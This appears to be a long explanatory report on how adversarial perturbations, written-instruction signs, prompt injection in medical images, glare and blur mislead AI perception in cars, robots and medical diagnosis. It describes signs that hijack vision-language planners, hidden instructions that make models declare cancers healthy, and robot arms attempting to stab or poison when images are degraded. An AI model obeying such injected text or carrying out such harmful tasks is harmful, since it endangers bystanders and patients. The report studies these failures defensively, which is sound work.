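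A table in Li and colleagues' survey lists 14 physical attacks on vision systems. According to the table, four were tested on real-world data, five in a driving simulator or game engine, and the rest on existing collections of images or recordings. The table somewhat understates how realistic this research is, since it lists only two image collections for the 2018 attack. Still, few of these attacks were tested on a product that people can buy.

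Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands, which they borrowed or rented. The attacks use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and one of them, RP2, uses the method behind the 2018 stop sign. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. They computed the stickers on two stand-in networks and tried them on the cars as transfer attacks, driving past the altered signs at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

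One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each pairing with three attacks and two stand-in models, making 30 combinations, and tried each combination three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

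Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car. None of the six combinations worked against its speed-limit function. The published success rates did not predict these results. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. RP2, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, was one of the two that worked.

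The low average suggests that a random sticker is unlikely to fool a random car, but an attacker could rent one popular model and look for a sticker that works on every car with the same software. Three runs are also too few to rule out moderately effective attacks, because an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases. A success in this test meant only that the car did not display the stop sign to its driver. A driver who was watching the road would still have seen the sign itself.

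### Why it is harder to hide a sign than to fake one

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

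A car with such a memory needs to detect the sign only once. Suppose there are n moments during the approach at which it could detect and store a sign, and that an attack works at each moment with probability p. Someone hiding a real sign has to succeed at every moment, while someone faking a sign has to succeed only once:

Hiding: pⁿ

Faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car checks for a sign at 20 independent moments as it approaches, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it at every moment on only 12% of approaches, because 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. An attack that fakes a sign only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once on 88% of approaches. With five moments, the rates are 59% for hiding and 41% for faking.

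These figures assume that the moments are independent. In practice they are not, because the light, the angle and the stickers change little from one moment to the next. If the light allowed the attack to work throughout nine approaches in ten and prevented it throughout the tenth, hiding would succeed 90% of the time, however many moments there were. The true rate should lie between these extremes. The independent calculation is most useful as a warning against relying on averages. In tests with full knowledge of a detector, RP2 hid a stop sign almost every time from 20 to 30 metres away, but only 10% of the time from 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over the whole approach, but Wang and colleagues estimate that, allowing for memory, it would succeed on 6.6% of approaches.

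Their formula also depends on speed, which makes the rooftop results less reassuring. Suppose a car has to see a sign for one second to store it, and can recognise it from 30 metres away. At 5 mph the approach takes about 13 seconds, so an attack with a 90% chance of working in each second hides the sign on 24% of approaches. At 35 mph the approach takes about two seconds, and the same attack hides the sign on 82% of approaches. If memory did protect the cars, they would be less safe in traffic than the slow test indicated, unless the stickers also work less well at higher speed.

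Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failures, though. The stickers worked on only one car, which had a memory for signs, and all six combinations failed on the one car without it. The cars' networks may differ too much from the stand-ins for the stickers to work.

Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars. Using research networks and another of the three published methods, they estimated that a transfer attack would hide a stop sign on 12.4% of approaches and fake one on 64.2%. Memory would then make a car less vulnerable to hidden signs and more vulnerable to fake ones. Even without an attack, a car that has glimpsed a sign between two flashes of glare will remember it, but a car that mistakes a picture on an advertisement for a sign may remember that too.

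Storing a detection for a minute is reasonable only because signs stay where they are. Pedestrians and other cars move, so the software must keep detecting them, and a few seconds of failure can cause a crash.

### Signs with written instructions

Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. Such a model can read, so an attacker can try to give it instructions on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for effective wording with the help of a language model, then adjusts the sign's colour, font size and position. The search for colours and sizes resembles the search for a small perturbation, although the sign itself is not one, since anyone can see it.

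The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives the success rates.

| Task | What the researchers tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an empty roof over a crowded one for an emergency landing | Simulated drone | 68.1% |
| The same choice, with the drone's actions fed back into the simulation | Simulated drone | 92% |
| Deciding how to drive | DriveLM, a driving system based on a vision-language model | 81.8% |
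| Finding a police car | CloudTrack, tracking software for drones | 95.5% |
| Stopping for an obstacle | Small robot car | More than 87% |

The Decoder's headline overstates what the experiment showed. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the only real vehicle tested was a small robot car in a university building. The written signs worked there in good and bad light, but the team had yet to test them in conditions such as heavy rain. The team also planned to compare the signs with attacks that use blur or visual noise but had not yet done so, so the results don't establish which method is more dangerous.

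The models' explanations indicate that better vision would not have prevented these errors. In the test with the robot car, the model recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded from a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" that it was safe to continue. DriveLM chose to turn left because of a sign, although pedestrians were crossing. A simple emergency brake that measures the distance to an obstacle would be a good safeguard against this attack because it can't read signs. Bystanders can't be relied on to notice the attack, because it also worked with signs in Chinese and Spanish, which they may not understand.

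Written instructions can also misdirect robot arms. In one scenario from *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a short note on a coffee cup's lid makes an arm extend fully, which could injure someone nearby. Arab48's news report *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) says the researchers ran 5,670 trials with models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models differed in how easily the notes misled them. Some notes that claimed to come from an authority, or that directly contradicted the operator's instructions, often succeeded.

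### Attacks from inside a small car

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) also used small robot cars, which moved at 1 to 2 metres per second. In each car, a network used images of the road from one camera to predict a point to steer towards. In most tests, the attacker had already broken into the car's software and could alter the camera images before they reached the network.

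An intruder in the car's software could compute the perturbation with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues or with a version that takes many small steps. The many-step version disturbed the steering, but it noticeably slowed the car's computer because it had to recompute the perturbation while the car was driving. The intruder could instead replace the network's steering commands, which caused large errors with hardly any extra computation. An attacker who is already inside the software therefore has little use for a perturbation, as the sceptics would predict.

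In one attack, the researchers did not need to break into the cars' systems. They projected false lane lines onto the floor, and the cars steered towards them. The lines were visible, but a bystander might take them for real markings. The cars had only one camera and no defences, so the experiment is weak evidence about a commercial car with several sensors.

Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks which made a network miss objects more than 70% of the time had no effect on a complete driving system. But they also cite Sato and colleagues, who found that a computed patch on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. Li and colleagues' table lists the road patch as tested on recorded drives and in a simulator, so the result doesn't prove that a car on a public road would do the same. The patch is still more worrying than an attack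 that hides a stop sign, because it leaves the driver no time to intervene.

### Patterns that change the apparent distance

Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the software computes its distance Z from this shift:

Z = fB / d

Here d is the shift in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and f the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. On a fence whose bars repeat every five pixels, shifts of 10, 15 and 20 pixels all match about equally well, so the fence could appear 30, 20 or 15 metres away.

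University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The driving system then judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at a closed test site. The university's announcement reports that the weakness affects several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. It gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that the error can occur but doesn't indicate how often.

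Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stresses that this can happen without an attacker, because regular patterns such as fences also appear in ordinary surroundings. Her team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong distance, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to them. These changes could protect against both accidents and attacks, because both arise from the same ambiguity.

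In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simply repeated pattern had almost no effect, and the system estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. The researchers concluded that a small patch needs a more carefully structured pattern, but the Florida team says a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Both may be right, because the two groups tested different systems and patterns.

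Other attacks hide obstacles. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a computed surface camouflage that makes two-camera systems blend an object into the background. The researchers tested it in simulation and with real cameras. When they fed the results into complete perception software for driving, the software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. This error is more dangerous than the one in Florida's example, because a car won't brake for an obstacle it doesn't detect.

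Damage to one lens can make a two-camera system misjudge distance. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial two-camera unit, which produced a streak of light in its picture. Where the streak appeared, the unit reported a surface about 2 metres ahead, although the real one was 21 metres away. The software computes one distance from both pictures, so the undamaged camera did not provide an independent check. An attacker would need access to the car to scratch the lens, and someone with that access could also cut a brake line. But ordinary wear can damage lenses too, so a system that can't detect a damaged lens is unsafe even without an attacker.

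### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

No computed perturbation is publicly documented as having caused a crash on an ordinary road, but poor visibility has been linked to several crashes. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which a driver must supervise at all times despite its name. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the regulator acted after a Model Y with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian. The original case also included three other crashes with FSD switched on, one of which reportedly caused an injury.

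On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal and two with injuries. NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, because the company stopped using radar in 2021. Separate software is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since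 updated the warning software, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

A late warning is of little use at high speed. Suppose a driver relying on FSD needs 2.5 seconds to understand a warning and start braking, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 69 metres before the brakes take effect and another 55 metres before it stops. The warning therefore has to come at least four and a half seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed.

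In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request with a deadline of 12 August. It asked for all the material underlying an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us", and for Tesla's reasons for changing the visibility warning from red to yellow and removing its sound. Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly cautions that the document's contents are not public, and that its title doesn't prove Tesla considered removing radar a mistake. The article counts only one injured person in the nine crashes.

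News reports up to mid-November 2026 mention neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. That month Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot system was reportedly active. Nothing so far links these crashes to poor visibility, so they don't count toward the nine.

To judge whether nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a high rate, investigators would need to know how far these cars drove with FSD in glare, fog or dust, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check little of this. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the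 regulator's page for the case were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

Glare and perturbations also need different remedies. A perturbed picture still contains everything a person needs to recognise the pedestrian, so a better network could get it right. If the sun has washed out that part of the picture, the information is missing and training can't recover it. The car then needs a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light, or it has to detect that its camera is blinded and slow down early.

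### Robot arms with blurred cameras

Poor images can also keep a robot from recognizing that a task is dangerous and refusing it. In November 2026 Robocurve, a US company that tests robot safety, published an experiment called RoboSpoof, which connected five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a pair of robot arms with three low-resolution cameras. Each model received five dangerous instructions, such as to stab an object that was actually a baby doll or to pour a drink that was actually bleach.

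ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports tests in which models received images of a scene that were clear, blurred as if through an unclear lens, or altered to make the danger look harmless by showing the doll as an apple. In 300 trials of each kind, the models attempted the task 81 times with clear images (27%), 263 times with blurred ones (88%) and 291 times with altered ones (97%).

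Plain blur added 182 attempts, nearly as many as the 210 from the tailored alterations. An attacker who wants a robot to overlook a danger may only need to smear grease on its lens. But the researchers chose the strength of the blur, so the result doesn't show how dirty a real lens would have to be.

Every trial began with a dangerous instruction, so the blur did not make the models start anything on their own. Someone who told a robot to stab a doll would usually know what was on the table. An accident with the bleach is more realistic, because someone with poor eyesight might ask a household robot to pour a drink from a bottle on the counter when only the robot could have read the label.

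The figures also count attempts, not completed tasks. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a similar test that Robocurve had run in September 2026 with undistorted images. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials. On the four other tasks, it and GPT-6 Astra together made an attempt in 158 of 160 trials. Across all five tasks, Fable succeeded in 34 of its 80 attempts and Astra in 60 of its 97. The robots' clumsiness prevented many of these harmful outcomes, and that protection will shrink as robots improve.

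With clear images, the rate was 27% in the November test but almost 100% on most tasks in the September test. The tests used different tasks and some different models, and Arab48 reports that the models in the November test had instructions not to carry out harmful tasks. Blur can only matter where a model would otherwise refuse, so a clear image doesn't protect a robot that would attempt the task anyway.

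### Which errors could kill

A car can usually stay safe even if stickers hide a stop sign from its neural network. It may have detected the sign from further away and remembered it, a human driver can see it, and a driverless car may have it on a map. Someone is likely to die only if all of these safeguards fail while another vehicle is crossing at speed. That can happen, but an attacker can't easily arrange it and would have to leave the stickers in public view until it did.

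When a false sign or obstacle makes a car brake for no reason, the danger depends mostly on the vehicle behind. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, the car in front slows by 8 metres per second every second, and the following driver starts to brake equally hard after 1.5 seconds. If he was two seconds behind, he stops about 14 metres short of the car in front. If he was one second behind, he hits it while travelling about 43 km/h faster than it is. Most people in modern cars would survive that, but a motorcyclist might not. A heavy lorry needs more room to stop.

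Failing to detect an obstacle is much more dangerous than misreading a sign, because the car may hit the obstacle at full speed. Neither the car's memory for signs nor other drivers' caution protects a pedestrian in its path. Only the driver or a different kind of sensor can prevent the collision, and the crashes under investigation in the US show that the driver may get no useful warning. On present evidence, glare and fog are more likely to cause this error than attacks, which have so far caused it mainly in simulations and controlled tests. A patch that steers a car out of its lane could also be deadly if it works on real roads, because it can put the car in front of oncoming traffic before the driver reacts.

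In an emergency, a drone may have no supervisor who can intervene in time. If it lands on a crowded roof, whether anyone dies depends largely on its weight and rotors. The experiments with written signs show that a model can choose the wrong roof, but only in simulation. A drone that also checked for people with a heat sensor might reject that roof.

For robots, Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends safety measures that don't depend on the AI being right, including protective zones around people. Limits on an arm's speed and force could also reduce the harm from many errors, such as when a note on a coffee cup makes the arm stretch out suddenly. These limits would not stop a robot from pouring bleach into someone's glass, because the movements are slow, gentle and normal. To prevent that, the robot would need another way to identify the liquid, or its owner would have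 to keep the bleach where the arm can't reach it.

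## What perturbed inputs can do in medicine

In medicine, the person who takes a picture often also sends the file to the network that reads it, and that person's income may depend on the result. They could alter the file directly, without having to allow for weather, distance and a moving camera as an attacker trying to mislead a car must.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argued that medicine is unusually vulnerable to perturbed inputs, partly because of how it is billed. *Science* published a version of the argument in 2019. US hospitals and doctors send insurers a code for each diagnosis and treatment, and the codes largely determine the payment. Some hospitals and doctors choose codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. Insurers spend millions on catching them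 and often demand a test result as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for a neural network's confirmation too. Anyone who could secretly influence the network's output could then influence the payment.

They cited a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a network to confirm from a photograph that a mole needed surgery, a dermatologist like him could perturb the photograph to get that confirmation. He could also choose only borderline moles, on which specialists disagree, so a human reviewer would have trouble proving anything was wrong.

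Insurers and drug companies also have motives to perturb medical images. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a network confirms the disease could perturb the images of mild cases so that the network doesn't confirm it. A drug company could make tumours in a clinical trial appear to shrink.

A cheat could send another patient's image instead. But X-rays and retinal images are almost as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything the same doctor has submitted. A perturbed image would pass both comparisons because it still shows the right patient.

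### The early tests on eyes, chests and skin

Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks, one each to recognise eye damage from diabetes, a collapsed lung and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). They perturbed the images within a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. They computed the transfer attacks on a separately trained network of the same design. They also computed a conspicuous patch meant to work on any image and compared it with a patch cut from a real image of the opposite diagnosis.

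| Share of images classified correctly | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box perturbation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfer perturbation | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each network had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of zero means the attacker chose every diagnosis. The transfer attacks were made easier by knowledge of the target's design, which a real attacker may not have. However, most medical networks at the time were adapted from a few public ones, which would have made the design easier to guess.

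Finlayson and colleagues suggested that an eye doctor could stick such a patch on the camera's lens, which would alter every image before software could record the original. They added their patches digitally, so they did not test this.

### What health fraudsters have done instead

Healthcare fraud gives people a financial motive to perturb inputs to medical AI. *The Emerging Risk of AI Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (2026) puts improper payments in Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, at more than $100 billion a year. It attributes the large majority of documented fraud losses to organised criminals and healthcare providers rather than patients.

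No publicly documented case seems to involve a computed perturbation, though. The trade publication Dentistry Today describes cruder methods that the company Pearl found when it ran its software on dental claims. One provider had used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get expensive dentures approved for almost 40 patients. Another had submitted one patient's X-rays 18 times. In 2022 a jury convicted the Wisconsin dentist Scott Charmoli. Prosecutors said he had damaged patients' teeth with his drill and sent insurers images of the damage. Even a perfectly robust network would have accepted those images, because the damage was real.

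The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An insurer that received a perturbed photograph would see a plausible picture and a matching output from the network, and would have little reason to investigate. Pearl's software could find identical X-rays but not manipulated ones. But a perturbation is useful only if the payment depends on a network's output, and many false claims need no picture.

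Software that catches reused X-rays will push fraudsters towards new images, which they can generate. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that more experienced radiologists were no better than less experienced ones at recognising synthetic X-rays. *Jekyll* (2021) had already shown how a generative network could add signs of a disease to a patient's own X-ray or retinal image.

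### Perturbed scans and newer networks

Medical networks have improved since 2018, but small input changes still easily cause errors. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites tests that changed each pixel by at most 0.004, about one brightness step. Accuracy fell to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans.

Those attackers could fit each perturbation to its image. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a single noise pattern and added it to every image. They attacked large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into embeddings, which other programs use to diagnose disease. The pattern changed pixel values by up to 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the network used to compute it, accuracy in telling nine kinds of tissue apart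 fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to guessing. On two networks they had not used to compute the pattern, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and from 96.4% to 48.7%.

An attacker with such a pattern doesn't need to see the patient's tissue beforehand. Malicious software in a laboratory's scanner could add it to every picture. But the pattern doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives, and a laboratory would probably notice if its results suddenly stopped making sense. To target a single patient, a perturbation made for that patient's image would work better. In the same study, such perturbations reduced accuracy to zero on the images they were made for, while accuracy on other images stayed at 95%.

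The damage was also smaller in a more realistic task. A model that answers questions about whole tissue slides was right 54.2% of the time without the pattern and 49.1% with it. The losses were larger on some questions. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors choose drugs for breast cancer. Blurring the pictures largely removed the effect, but it also removed detail that pathologists need, and a pattern computed to account for the blur still worked.

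Perturbations have also led consumer chatbots to approve a dangerous drug, and general models make similar mistakes with perturbed scans. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the background of medical images, not the diseased area, within a limit of 16/255. They computed the changes on versions of CLIP and tested them on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a model that had reported a possible tumour on a brain scan reported a normal brain after the change.

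Another language model rated how far each attack had changed the diagnosis while keeping it plausible. Ghosh and colleagues combined this rating with the altered image's similarity to the original into a score between 0 and 1. The attack scored about 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.67 on InternVL, an open model. These scores are not success rates, and they may partly reflect the models' ordinary mistakes, since the results table has no row for unaltered images. The improvement over earlier attacks is also uncertain, because the text gives 0.225 as the best earlier score on GPT-5 but the table lists one of 0.33.

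### Instructions hidden in cancer images

An attacker can also write an instruction into a scan. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images of 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, the researchers asked four models to describe the images and told the models to say that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the prompt, in the image or in the preceding image. Some of the text in the images was tiny or barely darker than its background.

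| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text can be as hard to see as a computed perturbation, but it is a written instruction, like those that misled agents on web pages. Software that searches images for writing could find it, and training a model to ignore instructions in images could stop the attack. Neither measure would help against a perturbation that makes a network classify a tumour as healthy tissue. Very faint text was less effective against the two Claude models, presumably because they could not always read it.

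Clusmann and colleagues added a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first, but this did not reliably help. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not protect the other three models. All four models date from 2024 and missed many cancers even without an attack.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy. A false message shown throughout the clip lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. A message shown only briefly lowered accuracy less.

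In ten clips with visible bleeding, the text "No bleeding detected" reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. In clips without bleeding, the opposite message caused false alarms and reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL, an open model, from 70% to 3%. A surgeon would normally see the bleeding anyway, so false alarms may be the greater nuisance, since staff who hear too many may switch the system off.

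### Blur, noise and ink

Hospitals produce imperfect images every day because patients move, scanners differ and software compresses files. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests medical models on simulated faults of this kind, including the streaks that metal causes in CT scans.

How much these disturbances reduce accuracy depends heavily on the network and the images. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven sets of medical images, with only 50 training images per class. They tested the networks with noise, blur, compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and missing patches. The network that did best overall kept 92% of its original score under these disturbances, but only 18% under a many-step attack with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

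Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found far greater losses of accuracy from ordinary disturbances. Their network classified 88.6% of tissue images correctly, but only 24.9% of disturbed ones and almost none under attack. On retinal scans, ordinary disturbances reduced accuracy from 82.9% to 27.7%. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so blur or noise may have destroyed details that a full-size image would retain.

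In the first study, one attacked image reduced performance about as much as ten disturbed ones. For the tissue images in the second study, one attacked image reduced it about as much as one and a half disturbed ones. Like fog at the railway crossings, blur could therefore do more total harm than attacks if it is much more common.

Mouton and colleagues also tested why networks are so fragile. They perturbed training images so that a network misclassified them, gave them the wrong labels, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing. It must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images but that people can't interpret. Such patterns improve accuracy on clean images, but both attacks and ordinary disturbances can destroy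 them. Adversarial training made the network rely on them less. Its accuracy rose to 45.8% on disturbed tissue images but fell to 76.1% on clean ones.

Some disturbances harm a network's accuracy more than others. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* tested a network that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease. Its score was the probability that it would rate an image with a given sign above an image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Blur and strong compression lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.07, but sensor noise reduced it to 0.539 on one set of images. The developers had left noise out of the training because it hides the smallest signs.

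In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) altered 640 X-rays of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Blur lowered the network's accuracy most. A common method of increasing contrast, meant to bring out detail, made the network miss more fractures.

Networks that read medical images can make more errors when the images contain ink marks or come from a different hospital. In 2019 Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma detector on 107 harmless moles before and after someone had marked the surrounding skin with surgical ink. It correctly classified 84% of the unmarked moles as harmless but only 46% of the marked ones, probably because doctors tend to mark suspicious moles and the network had learned to associate ink with cancer. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a pneumonia detector did significantly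 worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. Differences in scanners and patients may each explain part of this.

### From an altered scan to a missed tumour

Suppose a man has a CT scan at a private imaging centre, and it shows a lung tumour 10 millimetres across. The centre sends the scan to a hospital, where a neural network examines it before a radiologist does. An employee at the centre, an intruder in the hospital's image archive or the company that runs the neural network could alter the file. Clusmann and colleagues point out that patients often bring scans on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter an image on its way to an outside AI service.

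A radiologist looking at a perturbed scan would still see the tumour. If the attacker altered only the copy sent to the AI service, the radiologist would see the original, so the change wouldn't need to be small.

Whether the error matters depends on how the hospital uses the network. Suppose the radiologist alone finds 85 of 100 such tumours, the network also finds 85, and their misses are independent. Together they find about 98. An attack that makes the network miss all the tumours reduces this to 85, the same as without a network. But if the radiologist has learned to look less carefully at scans the network marks as clear, and now finds only 70, the patients would be better off without the network.

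The hospital may also use the network to choose which scans the radiologist reads first. The altered scan would then go to the bottom of the list, which might delay the diagnosis by a few days. The error is most dangerous if the hospital lets the network clear scans on its own, because nobody may look at the man's lungs again until his next scan or until he falls ill.

A person who reread the scan would probably catch the error, but a second network might not. The hospital keeps the scan, so it can correct the diagnosis at any time, but the tumour grows in the meantime. If the tumour doubles in volume every four months, after a year its volume will be eight times as large and it will be 20 millimetres across. A delay of a few days would probably not harm the man, but after a year it could be too late to cure him.

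### Whether an attacker has simpler ways to do harm

Someone who can alter a scan can usually also delete it, swap two patients' names or change the written report. Extortionists don't need subtle changes, because they can lock a hospital out of all its records.

If a doctor will look at the scan, forging its visible content is also more effective than perturbing it. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues used a generative network to add lung tumours to CT scans and remove real ones. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering nearly always believed the forged scans. A second human reading, the best protection against a perturbation, would do little against such a forgery.

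The objection is therefore convincing for sabotage in a hospital where doctors read the scans. It is weaker for billing fraud, because a dermatologist who perturbs his own photographs doesn't have to break into anything and wants them to pass a later inspection. But he too can submit false billing codes or generated pictures, or perform unnecessary operations on real patients, none of which requires knowledge of the insurer's network.

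### Devices that act without a clinician

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. If the software wrongly clears a patient, nobody may notice until the next examination. But the disease usually develops over months or years, so regular screening gives the clinic another chance to find it.

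Automated treatment can leave much less time to catch mistakes. In some forms of radiotherapy, software follows a tumour on X-ray video as the patient breathes, so that the beam can hit it. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* warns that mistakes in this field lead directly to too little radiation in the tumour or too much in healthy organs. It adds that a standard network does not indicate how uncertain its result is. If such a network misjudged the tumour's position, the beam could damage healthy tissue within seconds, and the dose could not be undone. A separate sensor that measures chest movement could stop the beam when its readings are inconsistent with the network's result. Stopping is usually safe, because staff can deliver the rest of the dose later.

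An insulin pump can also act while its user is asleep. It typically receives a blood-sugar reading every five minutes and adjusts the dose. A falsely high reading could make it give too much insulin, and the user's blood sugar could become dangerously low within hours. Small, computed changes to the readings are unlikely to cause this, because two hours of readings are only 24 numbers. By the earlier calculation for a single neuron, chosen changes would then have at most about five times the effect of random ones. Grossly false readings would be more effective for an attacker, and a faulty sensor can also produce them. A fixed limit on the dose and an alarm that uses a separate sensor would protect the user in both cases.

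### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask manufacturers to manage these risks but don't specify how large a perturbation a device must withstand. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. FDA guidance isn't binding, but in a January 2025 draft the agency listed deliberately altered inputs among the threats to AI devices and advised manufacturers to test their devices on data that represent the patients and equipment they will be used with.

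The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to work reliably and repeatably, and manufacturers to follow the state of the art in information security. From August 2028, the AI Act is due to require medical AI that needs an outside assessment to be robust as well. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act's product list that already covers cars, and few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that part.

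A manufacturer can meet much of this by protecting the image instead of changing the network. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that scanners store a cryptographic hash of each image as they take it. If the image were later changed by a perturbation, a hidden instruction or a forged tumour, it would no longer match the hash. This is cheaper than making a network robust and stops more kinds of tampering, provided that the hospital keeps the original file and someone checks the hash before the network processes the image. The check would not detect a patch on the lens, a patient who moved or ink on the skin, because these would already be in the image when it was hashed.

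## What failure would mean in aviation, weapons and infrastructure

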